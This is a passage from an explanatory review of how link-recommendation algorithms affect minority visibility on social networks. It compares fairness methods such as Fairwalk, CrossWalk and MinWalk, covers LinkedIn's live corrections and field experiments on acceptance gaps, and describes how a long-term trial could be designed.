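| 10 | 0.29 | Minority, 12% | Minority, 10% | Majority, 16% |
| Minority's share of attention | | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| Expected follows, relative to the original | | 100% | 98.9% | 95.9% |

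The quota on names replaces one majority account with a minority account. This reduces expected follows by about 1%, but the minority gets only 21% of the attention because two of its three accounts are at the bottom of the list. The quota on attention has to move minority accounts up the list, which reduces expected follows by about 4%. The loss depends on how likely the next minority candidates are to be followed. If the three minority accounts were about as likely to be followed as the majority accounts they displaced, either quota would have almost no effect on expected follows.

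Re-ranking can only use the candidates it receives. If a friend-of-friend search finds no minority accounts for a user, the platform has to search more widely or miss the quota for that user. It could instead apply the quota to all users' lists combined. It could then meet the quota by showing minority accounts mainly to minority users, which might preserve accuracy but leave majority users' lists unchanged.

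A quota also doesn't determine which minority accounts fill the places, so the same few popular ones could appear in every list. LinkedIn has used re-ranking on a live service, though to rank candidates in recruiters' searches rather than to suggest contacts.

### Several groups and overlapping groups

Researchers designed most of these methods for two groups. Separate quotas for each attribute can miss people who belong to two minorities. For example, a list of ten with quotas of five women and two Black people could consist of five white women, two Black men and three white men, which meets both quotas but includes no Black women.

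FairRARI can set a target for any number of groups, as long as each account belongs to exactly one. Kariotakis and Konar divided streamers on Twitch into four groups, based on whether they used mature language and whether they were official partners of the platform. FairRARI met its targets even in networks where the smallest group made up only 2% of the total. A platform could treat Black women as a separate group in the same way, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands would make 30.

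Rahman and colleagues suggest extending Fairwalk to groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Asian women, or adjusting it to preserve the groups' real proportions. Without that adjustment, adding groups would make small ones very prominent in the walks. If an account had contacts in all 30 groups, the walk would move to each group one time in 30, even if only one of the account's hundreds of contacts belonged to it.

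Small groups also make it harder to tell whether a fix is needed. Ferrara reports in his dissertation that standard fairness measures often flag violations that are mostly statistical noise in small combined groups, while missing substantial disparities in larger ones. A platform that corrected every measured gap among 30 groups could shift visibility in response to chance.

FairGD and AdaptGD, two 2026 methods by Wang and colleagues, gradually adjust the weights of existing follows to bring the PageRank of each of several groups closer to its target. AdaptGD does this separately for walks that start in each group, so it also accounts for what different groups of recipients would see. Neither method can add follows, so if no majority user follows anyone in a group, there is no link whose weight could be raised to send majority walks there. Kariotakis and Konar found that FairGD, AdaptGD,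 Fairwalk and CrossWalk all missed their targets substantially.

### What "fair" algorithms do for minority visibility

*Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations* (Potka, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods by the minority's top-rank share, which most of their designers had not measured. The comparison used six real networks, including Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress, emails at a European research institution and Facebook friendships. As in the simulations of Ferrara and colleagues, every account replaced one link per round for 30 rounds.

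They tested Fairwalk, CrossWalk, a personalised form of Fairness-Aware PageRank, and NodeSim. NodeSim uses one multiplier for steps inside a community and another for steps out of it. Within each kind of step, the walk is more likely to move to accounts that share contacts with the current one. They compared these methods with plain node2vec, which had already reduced the concentration of followers in the earlier simulations.

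The methods had very different effects on a 15% minority. CrossWalk raised the minority's share of the top ranks well above 15% in every network, and above 50% on Facebook. Fairwalk, NodeSim and the fair PageRank often left it below 15%, with results close to those of node2vec. The pattern held across nine combinations of settings, with the minority's share ranging from 49% to 57% under CrossWalk and from 9% to 12% under NodeSim.

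Fairwalk's weak result is consistent with Khajehnejad and colleagues' argument that the method fails when most accounts have no direct link to another group. The result does not contradict the gains on Instagram, because Rahman and colleagues measured groups' shares of suggestions in a single round, not their shares of the top ranks.

The fair PageRank also produced the most unequal distribution of links among individuals, and it was the only method under which the Gini coefficient did not tend to fall over time. Potka and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the fair PageRank controls the groups' total scores but still recommends the highest-scoring account, which is often a popular one.

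Potka and colleagues consider CrossWalk's effect excessive and warn that majority users might abandon a system that gave half of the top ranks to a minority with 15% of the accounts. This is a conjecture, since no users took part in the study. Their alternative, MinWalk, aims to make the minority's share of the top ranks match its share of the network. In a network of 1,000 accounts with a 15% minority, the top 100 should therefore contain 15 minority accounts. If the top 100 contains only five, MinWalk selects the ten lowest-ranked of its 95 majority accounts and changes the weights of their links so that walks passing through them lead to the minority more often.

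Their pseudocode begins by reweighting every link in the network, although they present this as a small intervention. Each link's weight becomes the average of the two accounts' shares of minority contacts. If neither account has any minority contacts, the weight is zero and no walk will use the link. In a homophilic network, this could remove many links between majority accounts from the walks before the targeted adjustment begins.

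MinWalk gave the minority more visibility than every method except CrossWalk in the Congress, email and Facebook networks, and usually kept inequality between individuals low. On data from the music services LastFM and Deezer, it gave the minority less visibility than any other method, including node2vec. Potka and colleagues count this as a success where the minority's share of visibility stays near 15%, because they aim for proportional visibility, not the highest possible share.

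Their minority group is also unusual. They used software to divide each network into densely connected communities, then combined the smallest ones into a single group. Its members may have nothing in common except that their communities are small, and most of their links stay inside those communities because of how the communities were defined. Women or members of an ethnic minority are usually spread across many communities, large and small, so the ranking of the algorithms could be different for them.

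## Whether the fixes work over time and what they cost

LinkedIn researchers have produced most of the published evidence on how corrected recommenders perform over many rounds or with real users. They have simulated some of these recommenders and tested others on the live platform.

### Equal exposure in a growing network

In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues tested whether equal exposure in suggestions leads to networks of equal size. They simulated 1,000 members, 35% of them in a minority, over 2,500 steps, and ran each simulation ten times. At the start, two majority members had a 4% chance of being connected, two minority members 3.2%, and a mixed pair 2.3%. Majority members therefore began with about 34 connections each and minority members with about 26, a difference of 30%.

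Members receive lists of 20 suggestions, and those with larger networks receive them more often. A suggestion is more likely to lead to a connection if the recipient has a large network, if the two members share many contacts, and if their profiles are similar. Majority members score higher on average because they have more connections and more shared contacts, even though group membership is not an input.

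The researchers compared three recommenders. The first only maximises the expected value of each list to its recipient. The second also gives the average member of each group equal exposure in every list, after allowing for the extra attention that top positions get. The third equalises the expected number of new connections per member across groups, so a group whose members are less likely to be accepted gets more exposure.

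Without a correction, the majority's lead doubled from 30% to 60%, and majority members received 75.5% of the exposure. The equal-exposure rule cut their share of exposure to 66.3%, close to their 65% share of the population. The difference in average network size still grew under this rule, but more slowly, and minority members ended with 2.1 more connections on average than without a correction. Under the rule based on expected connections, they ended with 2.6 more, but the gap still grew.

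Both rules correct who appears in the lists but not who receives and uses them. Under the second rule, majority members were 65.4% of the suggested people whom recipients connected with, almost exactly their population share. But each connection gives a new contact to both the recipient and the suggested person, and majority members gained 68.7% of all new contacts. They must therefore have been about 72% of the recipients who made a connection.

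The paper's figures leave some doubt about how unequal the result was in relative terms. The absolute gap grows whenever majority members take more than 65% of new connections, but their percentage lead grows only if they take more than the 70.7% they held at the start. They took 68.7% on average, which is below that second threshold, but Akpinar and colleagues report that the majority's share of all connections rose. Both can be true if the later steps, which produced more connections, were also more unequal.

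A mathematical model in the same paper shows a second reason why equal exposure falls short. In the model, each newcomer receives suggestions until they accept one, and they are more likely to accept an account from their own group. In the earlier example, the minority made up 20% of the network and both groups had a homophily of 0.8. Suppose that minority accounts now make up exactly 20% of suggestions.

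- A minority newcomer connects to a minority account with a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and to a majority account with a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the chance of each is 50%.
- A majority newcomer has weights of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of choosing a minority account is 5.9%.
- Existing minority accounts therefore receive 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5.9% = 14.7% of new links, despite getting 20% of the suggestions.

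When the newcomers' own ends of the links are included, the minority holds 17.4% of all link ends in the long run with equal exposure, compared with 16.2% without it. The correction closes about a third of the gap.

Akpinar and colleagues prove that a platform could completely close the gap between the groups in this model by withholding some suggestions and adjusting the number withheld as the minority's share of connections changes. The proof requires that members of both groups seek connections equally often. Showing users only members of their own group would also equalise the averages, but the researchers reject this because it would split the network in two.

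Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that people with thousands of contacts may stop looking at suggestions and wait for invitations. If so, their simulation's assumption about large networks is wrong and its results are too pessimistic. The simulation also leaves out dropped connections and connections made without the recommender.

### Results that change with time

*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) adds natural network growth to the model. Newcomers meet strangers and friends of friends, while a recommender runs for a limited period. The researchers compared each network with a version that never had a recommender.

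Friend-of-friend suggestions could at first make individuals' numbers of connections more equal and later make them much less equal. The increase in inequality could be even larger after the recommender had stopped. Each recommended link creates new friends of friends, through whom later newcomers find contacts without recommendations, so switching off a recommender does not undo its effects. These results concern inequality between individuals, not groups, but they show that a test lasting a few weeks can give the wrong result even for the direction of an effect.

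A simple before-and-after comparison can also make a correction look effective when the change came from who joined the network. Cao and colleagues followed employees' emails at Enron, Norwegian company boards and computer scientists' collaborations over several years. Women's share of the recommendations moved closer to half under every algorithm, but their share of each network was also rising. Relative to group size, the gap did not narrow at Enron or on the Norwegian boards, and it widened slightly among the computer scientists.

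*Improving the visibility of minorities through network growth interventions* (2022) simulated quotas for newcomers and found that even extreme quotas did little to improve the minority's ranking unless people also changed whom they linked to. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) and other recent work focus on better ways to measure fairness in a single set of predictions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) instead argues that fairness should be a long-term target and that no single intervention helps in every system.

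### LinkedIn's correction for less active members

Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe a correction that LinkedIn tested on connection suggestions. It aims for equality of opportunity, which here means that scores should have the same distribution in every group among candidates whom the viewer would invite to connect. The method does not guarantee each group a share of the list, because a group with few such candidates can still receive few recommendations.

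The adjustment replaces each candidate's score with its percentile among the successful candidates of the same group. If the median score of invited members is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in another, a candidate from the second group with a score of 0.4 ranks level with a candidate from the first with 0.6. The program can convert the percentiles back to the original scale and blend them with the original scores. In its live test, LinkedIn gave the corrected score a weight of 99%.

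People respond more to the top of a list, so past invitations are a biased guide to who would be invited. The method therefore gives more weight to invitations sent to people listed lower. If the third position draws half as many responses as the first, an invitation to someone in third counts twice as much.

Nandy and colleagues also tested equalised odds, a stricter version that requires score distributions to match among candidates who are not invited as well as among those who are. They met this requirement by randomly moving some scores between bands.

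The live test compared people who use LinkedIn infrequently with those who use it frequently, not genders or ethnic groups. Infrequent members rarely appear in the training data, so the model learns to favour people who are already active.

| Change for infrequent members | Equality of opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations accepted | +4.85% | +2.26% |

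Frequent members showed no statistically significant change in either measure. Acceptances rose slightly less than invitations, so the acceptance rate fell slightly, by just under 1%. The results are good evidence that a platform can redirect suggestions without an obvious loss of activity. They are weaker evidence that it can do so for minority users, because people's reluctance to connect with another ethnic group could reduce acceptances in a way that a candidate's low activity does not.

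VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes another change to "People You May Know". LinkedIn lowered the scores of people who already had many unanswered invitations, which halved the number of members with too many. Invitations fell by 1%, but visits by recipients rose by 1%. LinkedIn said at the time that it hoped to measure fairness by age, race and gender.

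### LinkedIn's correction for women

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a gender correction to "People Also Viewed", which suggests further profiles to someone looking at a profile and is LinkedIn's second-largest source of profile views. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model underestimated how many connections women would form. The correction recalibrated scores separately for each gender so that the same score predicted the same result for women and men.

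In a live experiment, the corrected system increased clicks and other actions on the suggested profiles by 2%. The researchers also compared how women responded to the requests and messages they received.

| Women's responses | Original system | Corrected system |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Connection requests reported as a problem | 4.7 per 100,000 | 4.6 per 100,000 |

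This is the closest thing in the literature to a successful live correction for a social group. Women were 45% of the suggested members, so it provides little evidence about small minorities, and the paper does not report how much their share of suggestions rose. The same woman could also appear with a corrected score to one viewer and an uncorrected score to another, which makes the comparison less clear. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call their check on women's responses a reasonable heuristic.

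LinkedIn's standard also leaves some disadvantages in place. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model has little evidence that anyone wants to connect with them, so it scores them low. The paper proposes exploration, such as using 5% of sessions to show promising members the system has little data on. It illustrates the plan with a hypothetical example, not a test result, in which a researcher whose suggestions are 75% men might eventually see 65%.

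Outsiders have found it hard to check how LinkedIn treats different groups. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, had to infer the gender and race of people in recruiters' search results. They found minority groups under-represented near the top for many queries. The same year, some women reported that their posts reached many more people after they changed their profiles to male. Fortune (2025) describes one woman whose reach rose by 220% and another whose visibility dropped, which she attributed to appearing to be a Black man. According to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn denied using demographic information to rank the feed. The women's tests were uncontrolled and covered only posts, so they are not evidence about connection suggestions.

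### Knowing who belongs to which group

These corrections require data on users' group membership, which is often sensitive. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may process data on ethnic origin or religion only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. Gender is not in this restricted category. Guessing a user's group creates a further risk, because a stored guess about someone's religion could leak.

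In LinkedIn's gender case, the best method that avoided group labels reduced the gap between the genders only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Calibration by gender removed the gap in the offline test. Gender-blind methods might do better elsewhere if missing information explains the gap, but LinkedIn searched widely and found no such information.

Voluntary disclosure is the safest source of labels, but it covers few users. More than 10 million people told LinkedIn something about their identity through a programme it started in the United States in 2021. If all of them are in the United States, they make up about 5% of LinkedIn's 199 million users there.

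Measuring a gap reveals less about individual users than correcting it does. A platform can falsify a known fraction of users' group labels at random and still recover the group total. Suppose it flips 10% of the labels, and minority accounts then appear to receive 34% of recommendations. The true share s satisfies 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.34, so s is 30%, even though nobody can be sure of any individual's label. LinkedIn also built a system that lets engineers test a model for bias without seeing the labels.

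Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues refuse to use falsified labels for corrections, because the platform would knowingly give some people the wrong score. The evidence therefore supports private measurement more strongly than private correction. None of these studies measured how often stored or guessed labels would harm users, so that remains open to debate.

### How users respond

Field experiments confirm that equal exposure does not always produce equal numbers of connections. For *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles of young men. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in the man's apparent race, which was changed in the photo with software. About 20,000 users each received a request from a Black profile and a white one, four weeks apart. They accepted 23% of requests from Black profiles and 26% of those from white profiles.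 At those rates, a Black user would need about 13% more requests to gain the same number of connections as a white user.

The researchers then swapped half of the photos and asked the new contacts for career advice. Black profiles received as many replies as white profiles with the same networks. The disadvantage came from smaller networks, which supports the idea that getting people to accept a connection matters more than improving what happens afterwards.

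Responses differ between under-represented groups. Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, had 80 automated accounts posing as doctoral students follow 6,920 users in the economics community on Twitter. White students were 12% more likely than Black students to be followed back, but women were 25% more likely than men. A correction that assumes every under-represented group meets the same reluctance would therefore be wrong for some groups. Both experiments measured responses to a person's direct approach, and people may react differently to a platform's suggestion.

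When users reject one group more often, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm or the users are responsible for the gap. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) develops a test to separate the two and uses it to check two LinkedIn algorithms for gender bias. Recalibration can correct a model that underestimates how often people would accept women, but if people do turn women down more often, an accurate score will still be lower for women.

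A platform could instead tell users about their own habits. In *FollowBias*, Matias, Szalavitz and Zuckerman showed Twitter users what percentage of the accounts they followed belonged to women. In the first trial, with 61 participants, seeing this percentage made users 45 percentage points more likely to increase it within a week. A second trial, with 78 participants, found no effect. Both trials covered only people who agreed to take part.

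None of these experiments tested whether users resent the corrections, so Potka and colleagues' fear that majority users would abandon a heavily corrected system is still conjecture. LinkedIn's live tests are evidence against it for modest changes, since activity rose or held steady. But those users did not know that a correction was in place, so they had no reason to object to it on principle.

### Minority stars

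In simulations by Akpinar and colleagues, the median minority member gained only one connection under either correction, less than half the average gain. The researchers warn of an "illusion of fairness". The repeated-round simulations on Tuenti data, which had no correction, produced far more extreme concentration.

A platform can respond by limiting how often it suggests any one account. LinkedIn reduced the number of overloaded recipients on its live service, which shows that this is feasible. Its published results do not show whether the redirected invitations went to ordinary members of minorities, and no live test has combined a per-account limit with a group-level correction.

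### Visibility and harassment

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues considered whether more exposure would bring women more unwanted contact, and found that the rate of reported requests fell by 1.8%. That is reassuring, but the total number of reports may still have risen. If women received more than about 1.8% more requests, they also reported more of them.

Reports are also so rare, at 4.7 per 100,000 requests, that a test would need about 35 million requests in each arm to detect a 10% rise (at 5% significance and 80% power). Many people never report harassment, and abuse may arrive through comments or messages instead of requests. LinkedIn users mostly appear under their real names in front of colleagues, so the result may not carry over to X or to religious and ethnic minorities. More harassment of these minorities is plausible, but there is no direct evidence from a corrected recommender.

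A platform could let people opt out of extra exposure. It could also stop promoting an account once reports about the requests it receives rise. Both measures are easy to justify, though none of these studies tested them.

### When equal shares are the wrong target

People may have good reasons for preferring their own group, such as a shared language or religion, and a quota could fill their lists with accounts they don't want. The People Also Viewed case partly answers this objection, because LinkedIn's model was showing women less often than users' own choices warranted, and the correction gave people more of what they wanted. A quota that goes beyond users' choices needs a different defence, such as that earlier recommendations or discrimination helped shape those choices.

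Population parity is harder to justify where a minority is already over-recommended. It would have taken suggestions away from teenagers on Tuenti and Pokec. In Cao and colleagues' data on the Enron and Norwegian networks, most algorithms recommended women more often than random choice did. A fixed rule to boost the minority would have widened those gaps. This is solid evidence that a platform should first measure how often a minority is recommended and correct only where it finds a shortfall.

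Some methods also measure parity by comparing only two kinds of predicted link, those within a group and those between groups. Suggestions can satisfy this rule without showing any minority user another minority user, if half of the links are between groups and the other half join majority accounts. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) found that methods with good scores on this kind of parity still over-represented one type of pair at the expense of another. It also showed that the score stays the same even if every pair from one group moves to the bottom of the list. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* later confirmed the problem with pair types in a wider range of settings.

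### What an adequate trial would measure

A useful trial would follow each group from the suggestion to its eventual effect on reach. In the following hypothetical case, minority accounts make up 20% of the network and receive 2,000 of 10,000 recommendations. The acceptance rates are the 23% and 26% from the LinkedIn experiment. The later rates are invented. People keep 70% of their new follows of minority accounts and 80% of their other new follows, and each remaining follow brings 8 views a month to a minority account or 10 to any other account.

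| Measure | Minority accounts | Majority accounts | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20.0% |
| Follows accepted | 460 | 2,080 | 18.1% |
| Follows kept after six months | 322 | 1,664 | 16.2% |
| Monthly views from those follows | 2,576 | 16,640 | 13.4% |

An audit of the first row would show perfect parity. Acceptance rates alone can also be misleading. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper, friend-of-friend suggestions in the 2010 IBM experiment had the highest acceptance rate but led to the least active connections.

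The trial would need to report results for the median member and the most-followed 1% of each group as well as the totals, and count unwanted contact both per person and per request. It should also record who receives and uses the suggestions, because both corrections by Akpinar and colleagues fell short in that respect.

A platform could test a correction by randomly assigning whole communities that have few links to one another, such as separate regions or language groups, to the old or corrected suggestions. Randomly assigning individual users would not be enough. If half of all users got corrected suggestions, their extra follows would go to minority accounts in both halves, so comparing the accounts' follower counts could show no difference even if the correction worked. The platform should run the trial for months, then switch the correction off in some communities to see how much of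 the change lasts.

LinkedIn has already run experiments on this scale. Popular Science's *LinkedIn’s recent social research reveals what helps get people jobs* reports that LinkedIn varied "People You May Know" from 2015 to 2019 to study how connections affect job mobility. LinkedIn has also checked whether ordinary product changes affect groups of users differently, Fortune reported in 2020. A trial comparing ethnic groups would be harder, mainly because enough members of each small group would first have to volunteer their ethnicity.
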